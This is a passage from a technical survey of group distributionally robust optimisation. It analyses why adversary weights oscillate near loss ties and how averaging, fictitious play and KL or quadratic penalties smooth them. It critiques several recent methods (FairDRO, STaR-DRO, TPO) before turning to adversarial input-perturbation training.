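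On a chi-square ball, φ also tends to have its minimum where all the losses are equal. With convex losses, a point where they are equal is a minimum if the ball contains weights that make the groups' weighted gradients cancel there, and a larger ball is more likely to contain such weights. Large neural networks can reach nearly equal losses even without the adversary, because a network that fits almost every training example has group losses that are all close to zero.

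### Closed-form weights on a chi-square ball

Jung and colleagues give a formula that makes the instability easy to see. Their ball is centred on equal weights for n groups and allows negative weights. Write v_i = q_i − 1/n for the change in each weight. These changes sum to zero, and the constraint becomes

Σ (1/n)(nq_i − 1)² = n Σ v_i² ≤ ρ,

so the vector v has length at most √(ρ/n). Let L̄ be the mean of the group losses and c_i = L_i − L̄ the centred losses. The payoff is then

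Σ q_i L_i = L̄ + Σ v_i c_i.

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the adversary does best by pointing v in the direction of c and making it as long as the constraint allows:

q_i = 1/n + √(ρ/n) × c_i/‖c‖.

If all the losses are equal, c is zero, the fraction is undefined, and every weighting in the ball is a best response. Otherwise each weight lies between 1/n − √(ρ(n−1))/n and 1/n + √(ρ(n−1))/n. If the radius ρ is at most 1/(n−1), no weight can be negative, so the formula also holds for a ball that excludes negative weights.

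Only the direction of c matters, so multiplying all the losses by a positive number leaves the weights unchanged. The adversary responds to a gap of one thousandth exactly as it would to a gap of one. A small change δ in the centred losses, at right angles to c, moves the weights by about

√(ρ/n) × ‖δ‖/‖c‖,

which grows without bound as the losses approach each other.

With three groups and ρ = 0.25, losses of 0.70, 0.50 and 0.30 give weights of 0.54, 0.33 and 0.13. Losses of 0.52, 0.50 and 0.48 give the same weights, because the differences between the losses have the same direction. Raising the second loss by 0.03 increases the second group's weight from 0.33 to 0.35 in the first case, but to 0.49 in the second, where it overtakes the first group's weight.

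With two groups, c can point in only two directions. The weight q_1 is (1 + √ρ)/2 if group 1 has the higher loss and (1 − √ρ)/2 if group 2 does. The weights stay constant as long as the same group has the higher loss, and each weight jumps by √ρ when the losses cross at a tie.

### Ties on the simplex and in the CVaR set

The best response is discontinuous in all three uncertainty sets, but the ties that cause jumps differ.

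| Uncertainty set | Ties that cause a jump | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Full simplex | Two groups share the highest loss | All the weight moves from one group to the other |
| CVaR | Two groups are equal at the cut-off where the weight runs out | Weight moves between these two groups, up to their caps |
| Small chi-square ball | All groups have equal losses | The weights can swing from any point on the ball's surface to any other |

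For example, with four equally large groups and α = 0.5, the CVaR adversary gives half the weight to each of the two worst groups. The weights stay the same if those two groups swap ranks, but if the second- and third-worst groups swap, half the weight moves from one to the other.

Ties between two groups are common during training because they require only one equation to hold, and the path of θ can easily cross such a boundary. A tie among all n groups requires n − 1 equations to hold at once. With many groups, the small ball therefore gives smooth weights over most of a training run, even where an adversary on the simplex would jump repeatedly. It has no such advantage with two groups, because n − 1 is then 1.

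A larger ball without negative weights lies between these cases. If the groups tied for the highest loss make up a share P of the reference distribution, the adversary has several best responses when ρ exceeds 1/P − 1. In the WMT experiments of Zhou and colleagues, ρ was 0.6 on the scale used here. German and French together made up 86% of the data, which puts their threshold at 0.17, so a tie between them for the highest loss would have given the adversary several best responses.

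### Feedback: the adversary's choice changes the worst group

The adversary's weights can oscillate without any randomness. When the adversary raises a group's weight, the model lowers that group's loss, often while raising the loss of another group, which then has the highest loss.

Max-oracle descent on the two-group example shows this when the adversary chooses from the full simplex and the model takes steps of size η = 0.01. Below θ = −0.25, group 1 has the higher loss and a gradient of about −2.5, so a step raises θ by about 0.025. Above −0.25, group 2 has the higher loss and a gradient of about 1.5, so a step lowers θ by about 0.015. After the initial approach, θ stays between −0.265 and −0.225, and the robust loss stays below 1.601, compared with a minimum of 1.5625.

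Meanwhile the weights keep jumping between (1, 0) and (0, 1). In eight successive rounds of such a run, the adversary picks groups 2, 2, 1, 2, 1, 2, 2 and 1. The model moves a total of about 0.15 in these rounds and ends almost where it started. With smaller steps, θ stays closer to −0.25, but the weights still jump just as far and about as often.

Group 1 is the choice in three of the eight rounds, or 37.5%, which is its weight at the saddle point. To see why, add up the model's steps:

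θ_T − θ_0 = −η Σ g_t,

where g_t is the gradient in round t. Since θ stays bounded, dividing by ηT shows that the average gradient tends to zero. If the adversary picks group 1 in a share s of the rounds, the average gradient near the tie is about −2.5s + 1.5(1 − s), and this is zero at s = 0.375. The saddle-point weights satisfy the same equation, because they are the weights that balance the two gradients at θ*.

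With a constant step size, the share is slightly off, by half the average distance of θ from −0.25. A decreasing step size removes this error. Steps of 1/(2t) keep the model at the average of its best responses, so θ equals the average of q_1 − q_2. The average of q_1 is therefore (1 + θ)/2, which tends to 0.375 as θ tends to −0.25.

Bolte, Pauwels and Ríos-Zertuche (2020), in *Long term dynamics of the subgradient method for Lipschitz path differentiable functions*, call this cancellation "oscillation compensation". They illustrate it with a convex function of two variables made up of three planes, whose gradients are g_1, g_2 and g_3. The subgradient method converges to the minimum but keeps jumping between the planes on the way. The proportions of time it spends on each one, counted in step sizes, converge to values λ_i with

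λ_1g_1 + λ_2g_2 + λ_3g_3 = 0.

The maximum of three linear group losses is a function of this kind, and the λ_i are then the saddle-point weights.

In any bounded run whose step sizes add up to infinity, the steps cancel on average even if the parameters circle forever around a poor solution, so this cancellation alone proves little. Bolte and colleagues prove that, with vanishing step sizes, the gradients also cancel on average near any point where the method spends a lasting share of its time, and that every such point is stationary. Their theorem covers convex functions and neural network losses with the usual activation functions.

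If θ converges to θ*, the average weights must therefore get closer to balancing the gradients at θ*. When several weightings balance them, as can happen with three tied groups and one parameter, the theorem does not guarantee that the average converges to one of them. Without convexity, balancing weights show only that θ* is stationary, so θ* and the weights need not form a saddle point.

Researchers in constrained optimisation have long relied on the same effect. The dual subgradient method assigns a multiplier to each constraint, solves an inner problem with the current multipliers, and then adjusts them. The inner solutions can jump while the multipliers settle, so users average the inner solutions. *On the Convergence Time of Dual Subgradient Methods for Strongly Convex Programs* (2015) traces this averaging back to Naum Shor. According to *Two-stage stochastic algorithm for solving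 large-scale (non)-convex separable optimization problems* (2026), early proofs showed that the averages converge but gave no rate, and a later proof gave a rate of 1/√k after k iterations. In robust training, θ corresponds to the multipliers and q to the inner solution.

### A smaller set makes the jumps smaller and rarer

In the two-group example, exact iterated best response on a chi-square ball around equal weights stops cycling once ρ is below 0.0625. Max-oracle descent has the same threshold but approaches it gradually.

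For ρ above 0.0625, the adversary switches between the two values (1 ± √ρ)/2, and the average of q_1 must again be 0.375. It therefore uses the higher value in a share

1/2 − 1/(8√ρ)

of the rounds. As the ball shrinks, the jumps become smaller and the higher value becomes rarer, until at ρ = 0.0625 the lower value is itself 0.375 and the adversary has no more reason to switch.

| ρ | Possible values of q_1 | θ under exact best responses | Share of rounds with the higher q_1 under max-oracle descent |
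|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 and 1 | Alternates between −1 and 1 | 37.5% |
| 0.25 | 0.25 and 0.75 | Alternates between −0.5 and 0.5 | 25% |
| 0.1 | 0.34 and 0.66 | Alternates between −0.32 and 0.32 | 10.5% |
| 0.04 | 0.4 and 0.6 | Settles at −0.2 | 0% |

A smaller ball can stabilize the losses, but it leaves the worst group with a higher loss. At ρ = 0.04, the losses settle at 1.44 and 1.64, while a larger ball lets the worst group's loss get down to 1.5625.

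### Noise: the adversary misreads nearly equal losses

The weights can also jump even when the model does not change. Suppose that two groups have exactly the same true loss, that the adversary's estimate of each loss has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.01, and that ρ = 0.25. The estimated difference is positive half the time, so q_1 is 0.75 in half of the rounds and 0.25 in the other half. If the adversary makes fresh estimates every round, the weights switch in half of all rounds. Reducing the standard deviation to 0.0001 would not make the jumps smaller or less frequent, because the true losses are exactly tied.

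More accurate loss estimates do help when the groups' true losses differ. The estimated difference has a standard deviation of 0.014, so when the true gap is 0.01, the adversary favours the wrong group in 24% of rounds. This falls to 8% at a gap of 0.02 and about 2% at 0.03. Robust training makes such mistakes more likely over time because it narrows the gaps.

Noise can therefore disturb a game that would settle if the losses were exact. In the two-group example with ρ = 0.06, just below the threshold, exact best responses settle at θ = −0.245, where group 2's loss is only 0.02 higher than group 1's. With the same estimation error, the adversary upweights the wrong group in about 8% of rounds. Each time, q_1 jumps from 0.38 to 0.62, and a model that gives a full best response moves from −0.245 to 0.245, then returns in the next round.

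Feedback and noise produce different switching patterns. In the max-oracle run above, the adversary never picks group 1 twice in a row, because a single step on group 1 always makes group 2 the worst. If the losses are tied and only noise decides the choice, the adversary repeats its last choice half the time. A more direct test is to freeze the model and estimate the losses again on new batches. If the weights still switch, noise is at least part of the cause.

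In practice, noise and feedback usually act together. Noise affects when the weights jump, while feedback keeps their averages near values that balance the gradients. In the earlier example with noisy loss estimates, where θ hovers around −0.19, q_1 averages about 0.405, much closer to the saddle-point weight of 0.375 than to the 0.5 that noise alone would produce.

### Oscillation in actual training runs

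The clearest published example comes from COMPAS, a dataset on criminal defendants that ProPublica released. The task is to predict who will reoffend, and the groups are Caucasian and non-Caucasian defendants. Jung and colleagues trained their logistic regression on it for 70 epochs, with one adversary for each label, and computed the adversaries' error rates on the full training set.

In a plot of the weights for one of the two labels, the unsmoothed weights oscillated whenever the group losses fluctuated, and smoothing the update largely removed the oscillation. The effect is so strong on this dataset because each adversary has only two groups. Under the closed form, an unsmoothed best response can therefore take only two values and has to jump between them.

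The radius was probably also large. In another plot of training on COMPAS, with smoothing, the more accurate group had a negative weight early on. That requires a radius ρ above 1, and at such a radius an unsmoothed adversary changes each weight by more than 1 at every switch. The same plot shows the gap in training accuracy between the groups shrinking to a negligible size, so the model was approaching a tie between them.

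Feedback and noise could both have contributed to the oscillation. The model trains for a whole epoch between updates, which gives it time to reverse which group has the higher error rate. The adversary measures error rates on all the training data, so they have no sampling error, but they still fluctuate because the parameters fluctuate from one mini-batch to the next. The smaller group with the plotted label has 822 defendants in the whole dataset, so a single changed prediction in the training data shifts its error rate by at least 0.12 percentage points, which is enough to reverse the weights when the groups are nearly tied.

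In the translation experiments of Zhou and colleagues, the adversary also gave a best response once per epoch, but on the TED data they describe only slow trends in the weights. Their adversary had eight groups and a small radius, so its weights would become unstable only if all eight losses were nearly equal after the baselines were subtracted. Running averages also steadied the losses. The number of groups probably explains part of the contrast with COMPAS, but no experiment has isolated its effect.

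Liu and colleagues observed instability on the full simplex when they trained image classifiers on data from ten clients. In some experiments, for example, each client's images were rotated by a different angle, and in others each client had only some of the classes. One of their baselines, max-oracle descent, takes every gradient step on the client with the highest loss. Its training curves oscillated and it converged slowly, and they attribute both problems to training on one client at a time. The eight rounds of the two-group example show how this can happen, because most of the steps near a tie cancel each other.

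The same baseline found the right solutions on seven small synthetic problems. The parameters can therefore still reach the right solution when the weights jump, as the theorems for max-oracle descent suggest.

### Why averaging the losses is not enough

Several methods let the adversary respond to a running average of the losses instead of the latest readings. In the noise example, the running average of Zhou and colleagues, in which each new reading has a coefficient of 0.1, reduces the typical error in each loss from 0.01 to 0.0023. But the closed form depends only on the direction of the differences, not their size, so q_1 is still either 0.25 or 0.75.

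The jumps do become rarer, because successive averages share most of their readings. For normally distributed errors, the difference between the two averages has a correlation of 0.9 from one round to the next, and it changes sign with probability

arccos(0.9)/π ≈ 0.14.

The weights therefore switch in 14% of rounds instead of 50%. If each new reading counts for only 0.01 of the average, they switch in 4.5% of rounds. An adversary that averages all past readings equally switches about 63 times in 10,000 rounds, compared with 5,000 times without averaging. Its switches become less frequent over time but never stop.

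Averaging has a further drawback under feedback because the average lags behind the true losses, so the adversary keeps favouring a group for some time after it stops being the worst. In the two-group example with η = 0.01 and the 0.1 rule, averaging cuts the adversary's switches by more than half, but θ swings between about −0.29 and −0.21, roughly twice the range without averaging.

Averaging the losses changes the adversary's input, but the weights still respond just as abruptly to that input. Limiting the size of a jump requires averaging the weights themselves, as Jung and colleagues do in their smoothed update.

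## The case for smoothing the adversary's response

When the losses are exact, best responses give a stronger guarantee for the model's parameters than small steps do, but small steps keep the adversary's weights from jumping. Supporters of smoothing want both advantages, so they have the adversary compute a best response in every round and either average it with earlier ones or penalise extreme weights.

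### Fictitious play

In *Iterative Solution of Games by Fictitious Play* (1951), George Brown proposed that each player respond to the average of the opponent's past moves instead of the latest one. Although the individual moves can keep changing forever, Julia Robinson proved the same year, in *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game*, that both players' averages approach equilibrium in every zero-sum game with finitely many moves.

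Robinson's argument gives a slow rate. With n moves per player, the bound on the duality gap shrinks as T^(−1/(2n−2)), so in a game with ten moves per player, halving the bound takes about 262,000 times as many rounds. Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that the true rate is 1/√T, at which halving the gap would take only four times as many rounds. Daskalakis and Pan (2014) disproved this in *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play*, with games in which the gap can fall as slowly as T^(−1/n). Their construction needs an adversarial rule for breaking ties between best responses, and they left open whether the conjecture holds under an ordinary fixed rule.

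*Optimism Without Regularization* has newer results for games with two moves per player. If each player counts the opponent's latest move twice, total regret stays bounded and the averages converge at a rate of 1/T. Regret can still grow as √T if the players only take turns.

Robust training has infinitely many possible θ, so Robinson's theorem does not cover it. Hofbauer and Sorin (2006), in *Best Response Dynamics for Continuous Zero-Sum Games*, treat payoffs that are convex for one player and concave for the other. They let both players drift continuously towards their best responses:

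dθ/dt = b(q) − θ and dq/dt = r(θ) − q,

where b(q) is the model's best response and r(θ) the adversary's. Write ψ(q) for the lowest weighted loss the model can reach against q. By Danskin's theorem and convexity, φ(θ) changes at a rate of at most F(b, r) − φ(θ), and ψ(q) changes at the rate F(b, r) − ψ(q). When we subtract, the common term cancels, so the duality gap φ(θ) − ψ(q) shrinks at least as fast as e^(−t).

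Fictitious play follows the same path in steps of size 1/t. These steps add up to about log T after T rounds, so the continuous-time rate of e^(−t) would become 1/T, except that finite steps overshoot wherever a best response jumps. Hofbauer and Sorin prove that the discrete version still converges.

### Averaging only the adversary's moves

Averaging the parameters of a neural network can produce a poor model, so in training it is more practical to average only the weights. If the group losses are strongly convex, this is enough. Suppose the model trains to its optimum for the current weights q_t, and the adversary then moves part of the way towards its best response q*_t:

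q_{t+1} = (1 − η_t)q_t + η_t q*_t.

By Danskin's theorem, the group losses at the model's optimum are the gradient of ψ at q_t. The adversary's best response is the point of the uncertainty set that lies furthest in the direction of this gradient. The update is therefore the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, a method from 1956 for maximising a concave function over a convex set, applied to ψ. If h_t is the distance of ψ(q_t) from its maximum and C measures how strongly ψ curves over the set, then

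h_{t+1} ≤ (1 − η_t)h_t + Cη_t²/2.

Exact iterated best response is the case η_t = 1. The first term then vanishes, and the inequality gives only h ≤ C/2 in every round, which does not rule out endless cycling. With η_t = 2/(t + 2), the inequality gives h_t ≤ 2C/(t + 2). If a single weighting maximises ψ, the weights converge to it, and the model's parameters also converge. The theorems for max-oracle descent give no such guarantee for the adversary's last iterate.

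Strong convexity matters because it makes the model's best response change gradually with the weights. In the non-convex game with losses 2θ − θ² and 1 − θ², smoothing the adversary brings the weights to (0.5, 0.5). It does not help a model that trains to the optimum, because that model keeps jumping between θ = 0 and θ = 1, the two worst points.

### FairDRO's objective

FairDRO, the fairness method of Jung and colleagues, uses this kind of averaging. Unfairness here means the largest gap in accuracy between any two groups within a class, averaged over the classes. With K classes, the method minimises

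(1/K) Σ_y max over q_y in U of Σ_i q_{y,i} L_{y,i}(θ),

where L_{y,i} is the error rate of group i on examples of class y, and U is the chi-square ball around equal weights, with negative weights allowed. With separate adversaries, a class that is hard for everyone does not attract weight away from an easier class with a large gap.

The closed form for the ball explains the choice. Each inner maximum equals the mean error rate plus √(ρ × variance of the error rates). For two groups, the standard deviation is half the gap, so the objective for each class becomes

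mean error + (√ρ/2) × gap.

For n groups, the standard deviation lies between 1/(√2 n) and 1/√2 times the gap. (Jung and colleagues print the reciprocals of these constants, but their own inequality gives the values here.)

With two groups and ρ = 1, the objective is the error rate of the worse group. For larger ρ, the objective also falls when the better group's error rises and the worse group's stays the same. That may have happened on Adult, a dataset for predicting income. FairDRO reduced the accuracy gap from 6.83 to 1.99 percentage points, but accuracy in the worse group fell from 76.86% to 75.60%. Without negative weights, accuracy in the worse group was 77.38%, though the gap was 5.76 points. A user who cares most about the worse group would prefer the version without negative weights.

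### Which responses count

Multiplicative updates cannot make a positive weight negative, so Jung and colleagues average best responses instead. Training runs for T epochs, numbered from 0, and after epoch t the adversary moves a fraction

η_t = 1 − t/T

of the way to its best response. The first update replaces the initial equal weights completely, and the last moves the weights only 1/T of the way. (The last update follows the final epoch of training, so it affects only the reported weights.) Every average lies in the ball because the ball is convex.

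To find how much each past response contributes to the final weights, multiply its own η by the factors 1 − η of all later updates. The response that is j-th from the end has η = j/T, so its share is

(j/T)(1 − 1/T)(1 − 2/T)…(1 − (j − 1)/T).

The last k responses together have the share

1 − (1 − 1/T)(1 − 2/T)…(1 − k/T) ≈ 1 − exp(−k(k + 1)/(2T)).

The same product appears in the birthday problem, where a few dozen people make a shared birthday likely in a 365-day year. Here too, the relevant number grows as √T. Jung and colleagues train for 70 epochs in most of their experiments, and √70 is about 8.

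| Responses | Share under FairDRO's schedule | Share under equal averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Last 4 | 14% | 6% |
| Last 8 | 42% | 11% |
| Last 17 | 91% | 24% |
| Last 25 | 99.5% | 36% |

The eighth response from the end counts most, at 7.5%, while the last contributes 1.4%. In effect, the final weights average somewhat more than a dozen recent responses, and the first 45 epochs contribute almost nothing. Equal averaging, as in fictitious play, would reduce noise more, but a seventh of the final weights would then come from the first ten epochs, when the model had barely started to learn.

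If two groups tie and noise determines each response independently, FairDRO's schedule reduces the standard deviation of the final weight to about 24% of its unsmoothed value. Averaging 18 responses equally would have the same effect. In the earlier noise example, where a group's weight jumps between 0.25 and 0.75, the standard deviation falls from 0.25 to 0.06.

Most of the smoothing comes late in the run. Halfway through, η is still 0.5, and it is below 0.1 only in the last six updates. In the two-group example with the full simplex and a model that trains to the optimum every epoch, θ can still swing between −0.63 and 0.38 at the halfway point. By the end, the weight of group 1 is between 0.37 and 0.39, close to its saddle-point value of 0.375. A longer run would not reduce the fraction of training that is unstable, because η depends only on t/T.

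There is a good reason to smooth late. With two groups, an adversary that falls short of its best response loses

|q_1 − q*_1| × |L_1 − L_2|

in payoff. At θ = 0.8 the losses differ by 4.2, so an adversary that keeps equal weights gives up 2.1. At θ = −0.24 the difference is 0.04, and an adversary playing the saddle-point weights gives up only 0.015, even though its best response is far away. This shortfall is the oracle error ε in the theorem for max-oracle descent. Smoothing therefore does little harm to the guarantee for θ near a tie, where the weights most need it, but a slow adversary can do real harm early in training.

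The schedule also makes the weights slow down whether or not they are near a saddle point. With two groups, no weight can change by more than η√ρ in an update, so at ρ = 1 the last update changes each weight by at most 0.014. Jung and colleagues attribute the convergence in their plots to this schedule but offer no theorem for the weights. A flat curve at the end of training is therefore not evidence of equilibrium. The adversary's shortfall φ(θ) − F(θ, q) and the size of the weighted gradient would be more informative, because both are zero at an unconstrained saddle point.

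If the group losses are strongly convex and the model trains to the optimum every epoch, the Frank–Wolfe inequality bounds this schedule's final error by about 0.63C/√T. After 70 epochs the bound is 0.07C, compared with 0.03C for steps of 2/(t + 2). Neither bound applies directly to FairDRO, because its model takes mini-batch steps and the model's loss differs from the adversary's.

### Penalising extreme weights

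The other way to stop the jumps is to change the adversary's payoff so that it always has a single best response. A common choice is to subtract a penalty based on the KL divergence from a fixed reference weighting p:

Σ q_i L_i − τ Σ q_i log(q_i/p_i).

Setting the derivative to zero, with a multiplier for the condition that the weights sum to one, gives the softmax response

q_i ∝ p_i exp(L_i/τ).

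This rule looks like exponentiated gradient, but it starts each update from a fixed reference, while exponentiated gradient starts from the last weights. With a fixed reference, a constant difference between two losses leads to a constant ratio between their weights.

The derivative of a weight q_i with respect to its own group's loss is q_i(1 − q_i)/τ, which is at most 1/(4τ). With two groups tied in loss, τ = 0.1 and independent errors of 0.01 in each loss, the weights have a standard deviation of about 0.035. On the chi-square ball, the same errors make the weights jump across its full width.

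The softmax response also depends on the size of the differences between losses. With equal reference weights and τ = 0.1, losses of 0.70, 0.50 and 0.30 give weights of 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, while losses of 0.52, 0.50 and 0.48 give 0.40, 0.33 and 0.27. The ball gives the same weights in both cases. The penalty is therefore steadier near a tie, but τ is hard to set for a whole run. Late in training, losses of 0.02 and 0.01 give almost equal weights even though one is twice the other.

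For n groups with equal reference weights, the penalised robust loss is

τ log((1/n) Σ exp(L_i/τ)),

which lies between the highest group loss minus τ log n and the highest group loss itself. Minimising it gives a model whose highest group loss is at most τ log n above the optimum. With 64 groups, keeping this excess below 0.1 requires τ of about 0.024. A smaller τ reduces the bias but makes the weights more sensitive, so the model needs smaller steps.

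### What a penalty costs exact best responses

A quadratic penalty shows this trade-off in the two-group example. Let the adversary maximise the weighted loss minus (λ/2)‖q − u‖², where u is the equal weighting (0.5, 0.5). With w = q_1 − q_2, its payoff is

(L_1 + L_2)/2 + w(L_1 − L_2)/2 − λw²/4,

and its best response is w = (L_1 − L_2)/λ, cut off at −1 and 1. The difference L_1 − L_2 is −4θ − 1, and the model's best response is θ = w. A full round of exact best responses is therefore

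θ ← −(4θ + 1)/λ,

as long as the cut-off does not apply. The only fixed point is θ = −1/(λ + 4), and each round multiplies the distance from it by −4/λ. The procedure converges only if λ exceeds 4.

| λ | Exact best responses | θ at the penalised saddle point | Worst group's loss there | Largest stable step for max-oracle descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Cycle between −1 and 1 | −0.244 | 1.57 | 0.024 |
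| 1 | Cycle between −1 and 1 | −0.200 | 1.64 | 0.20 |
| 5 | Settle | −0.111 | 1.79 | 0.56 |
| 8 | Settle | −0.083 | 1.84 | 0.67 |
| 20 | Settle | −0.042 | 1.92 | 0.83 |

At λ = 8, the game settles at θ ≈ −0.083, where the worst group's loss is 1.84 instead of the optimal 1.5625. Equal weights with no adversary would give a loss of 2, so the penalised adversary achieves little more than a third of the possible improvement. Even just above λ = 4, the loss is 1.77. The entropy penalty has the same problem, since exact best responses settle only if τ exceeds about 1.97, and at that value the worst group's loss is 1.76.

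Max-oracle descent does not need such a strong penalty. Each gradient step multiplies the distance from the saddle point by 1 − 2η(1 + 4/λ), so the method converges for any positive λ if η is below λ/(λ + 4). With λ = 0.1 the bias almost disappears, but the step size must stay below 0.024.

Averaging also lets a weak penalty stop the cycle when the model trains to the optimum. If the adversary moves only a tenth of the way to its penalised response each round, λ = 0.25 is enough for θ to settle at −0.235, with a worst-group loss of 1.58. Without the penalty, averaging with a fixed fraction would leave the weights oscillating around the tie, and a penalty this weak would leave the full cycle in place without averaging.

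An entropy penalty combines naturally with small steps. If the adversary takes exponentiated-gradient steps of size γ on the penalised payoff, its update is

q_{t+1,i} ∝ q_{t,i}^(1−γτ) × (p_i exp(L_i/τ))^(γτ).

The second factor contains the softmax response, so the update averages softmax responses on a logarithmic scale, with γτ as the fraction. Prompt-GDRO's rule has the same form up to rescaling, so it contains an implicit entropy penalty.

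### STaR-DRO and bounded multipliers

*STaR-DRO* (Fodeh, Puthiaraju and colleagues, 2026) combines several kinds of smoothing to fine-tune language models. The models read messages between patients and clinicians, assign communication codes to each sentence and mark the words that justify each code. The groups are nine codes, such as giving information or sharing a decision, with between 26 and 930 annotations each.

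Their adversary takes small steps instead of best responses. For each batch, the program updates running averages of the losses of the groups present and divides them by their mean, which gives a relative difficulty a_i. The new weights are

q_i ← (q_i^(α−1) + (α − 1)ηa_i − κ)_+^(1/(α−1)),

with α between 1.1 and 1.3 and κ chosen so that the weights sum to one. This rule comes from replacing the KL divergence in exponentiated gradient with one based on Tsallis entropy, a generalisation of ordinary entropy. Unlike the exponential rule, it can reduce a group's weight to exactly zero.

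The program does not multiply the losses by these weights. With n groups, it computes each group's excess e_i = (nq_i − 1)/(n − 1), replaces negative values with zero, and uses the multiplier

m_i = 1 + (M − 1)e_i^0.75,

with a ceiling M between 10 and 30. Groups at or below the uniform weight get a multiplier of 1. With nine groups and M = 10, a weight of 0.2 gives a multiplier of 2.6. The multiplier is bounded but very sensitive near the uniform weight of 0.111: a weight of 0.12 already gives 1.28, and 1.92 if M = 30.

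Emphasising hard groups also reduces the weight on easier ones, because the training loss divides the weighted sum by the sum of the multipliers. Fodeh and colleagues say that the multipliers do not suppress easier groups, but in a batch of three sentences with multipliers of 2.6, 2.6 and 1, the last gets 16% of the weight instead of 33%. A group with zero weight gets the same multiplier as one just below the uniform weight, so the exact zeros matter less than the method's name suggests.

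On the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the codes' F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 79.24 with ordinary fine-tuning, 80.02 with standard group DRO and 81.47 with STaR-DRO. On the three smaller models, standard group DRO scored an average of 1.91 points lower than ordinary fine-tuning. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, STaR-DRO raised the scores of two of these models by just over a point but slightly lowered the smallest model's score, from 77.86 to 77.78, which contradicts the paper's claim of gains at all four sizes.

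An ablation on the 3-billion-parameter model suggests that the bounded multipliers and running averages help. The full method gained 1.13 points over ordinary fine-tuning. The gain fell to 0.07 points without the running averages, and the method scored 0.55 points below ordinary fine-tuning without the multipliers. The ablation cannot show whether the Tsallis rule contributes, because no version replaces only that rule with the exponential one.

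A more serious concern is that the adversary sets a_i to zero for groups absent from a batch, which lowers their weights. With three sentences per batch, this happens to rare codes nearly all the time, so a rare group must be much harder than a common one to have the same average a_i. The group losses fit this explanation. Compared with standard group DRO, STaR-DRO reduced mean validation loss from 0.332 to 0.309 for frequent groups, but only from 0.286 to 0.2855 for rare ones.

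### A KL penalty that does not reach the weights

*Towards Fair and Robust Volumetric CT Classification* (Johnny, Guda et al., 2026) uses a KL penalty to stop group DRO from putting all its weight on one group of chest scans. In one task, the model detects COVID-19 and the groups are four hospitals. In the other, the groups are combinations of sex and diagnosis, and only 5 of the 734 training scans are from women with squamous cell carcinoma.

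The published objective is Σ q_i L_i + αKL(q‖u), where α is the penalty strength and u is the uniform weighting, but the adversary's update is ordinary exponentiated gradient without the penalty. The model's gradient step holds q constant, so the KL term has no gradient with respect to the model parameters θ. As printed, the penalty therefore changes the reported loss but neither player's update. If the adversary did maximise this objective, the plus sign would reward weights far from uniform.

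The scores look more like variation between runs than the effect of a penalty. For the four hospitals, the mean F1 score was 0.817 at α = 0, 0.824 at 0.1, 0.726 at 0.3 and 0.835 at 0.5. Johnny and colleagues attribute the drop at 0.3 to weights that are too uniform, but then the stronger penalty of 0.5 should have scored even lower. On the second task, the score was 0.804 at α = 0, 0.759 at 0.1, 0.787 at 0.3, 0.815 at 0.5 and 0.787 at 1. The software may differ from the printed equations, but these results are weak evidence for KL smoothing.

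This method also gives absent groups a loss of zero. In random batches of eight scans, women with squamous cell carcinoma appear in about 5% of batches and women with adenocarcinoma in about 78%, so the rarer group would need a loss roughly 15 times as high to receive the same average update. The algorithm of Sagawa and colleagues avoids this problem by sampling groups uniformly.

### Constrained group weights in TPO

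A hard limit on the weights can also make jumps smaller. Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, apply one to direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on pairs of answers to make the answer that people preferred more likely. They keep the group weights within a fixed total variation distance of the training proportions p:

(1/2) Σ |q_i − p_i| ≤ ρ.

The adversary can then move at most ρ of the total weight away from the original proportions. A full best response would move this amount from the groups with the lowest losses to the group with the highest loss, so it could still jump at ties. In the two-group example with equal proportions, exact best responses would settle only for ρ below 0.125. Jian and Yang instead take one exponentiated-gradient step and project the result onto the set, so both the step size and the constraint limit the movement. Their convergence theorem covers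 how close the best parameters for the sample are to the best parameters for the whole population, but not the path of the weights.

TPO also guards against changed prompts and wrong preference labels, and most of its gains seem to come from parts other than the group weights. In one test, where the mixture of six groups changed between training and testing, a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters had a worst-group accuracy of 76.15% with ordinary preference optimisation, 76.76% with only adaptive group weights, 80.43% with only protection against changed prompts, and 81.65% with the full method. For a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, the group weights alone made almost no difference (83.39% against 83.44%).

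## Adversaries that perturb inputs

In the other common form of the game, the adversary leaves the weights alone and changes the inputs themselves, too slightly for a person to notice. If no input value may change by more than r, the robust loss is

φ(θ) = mean over examples (x, y) of the max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ r of loss(θ; x + δ, y),

where y is the correct label, δ is the perturbation and ‖δ‖∞ is the size of its largest entry. Researchers call training on this objective adversarial training.

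### Why the adversary's answer is only approximate

The standard procedure, max-oracle descent on batches, comes from *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* by Madry and colleagues. For each batch, it searches for every image's worst perturbation against the current parameters, then updates the parameters with one gradient step on the perturbed batch.

The adversary's problem is much harder here than with group weights. A photograph from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images, has 3,072 values. A network's loss is not concave in them, so gradient ascent can stop at a local maximum. The usual search method, projected gradient descent (PGD), performs gradient ascent in this setting. It repeatedly moves every input value by a small step in the direction that raises the loss and clips any value that has moved further than r back to that limit. *Parameter Interpolation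 Adversarial Training for Robust Image Classification* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses 10 steps of 2/255 with r = 8/255, so each model step takes 11 gradient computations instead of one.

The fast gradient sign method is cheaper because it takes a single step of size r. For logistic regression that single step is already an exact best response, as Haldar and Song (2023), in *On Neural Network Approximation of Ideal Adversarial Attack*, explain. For neural networks they describe an ideal attack as a point that flows uphill without leaving the permitted region. Even this flow can stop at a saddle point, from which the loss could still rise. (Their paper also promises "convergence of adversarial training", but its rates are in the number of training examples, not in the number of rounds.)

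The theorem for max-oracle descent does not require the objective to be concave in the adversary's variable, so it can also apply to this game. However, its bound includes the gap between the loss the adversary achieves and the maximum possible loss, which is unknown for a large network.

### Features that the adversary can reverse

*Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2023) avoids this difficulty by studying a linear classifier, for which the worst perturbation has a formula. The paper then analyzes what happens when both players give full best responses.

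The label y is +1 or −1. Given the label, the features are independent of each other, and feature i has mean yμ_i. The classifier predicts the sign of w·x, where w is a list of coefficients, and the payoff of the game is

E max(0, 1 − y w·(x + δ)) + (λ/2)‖w‖².

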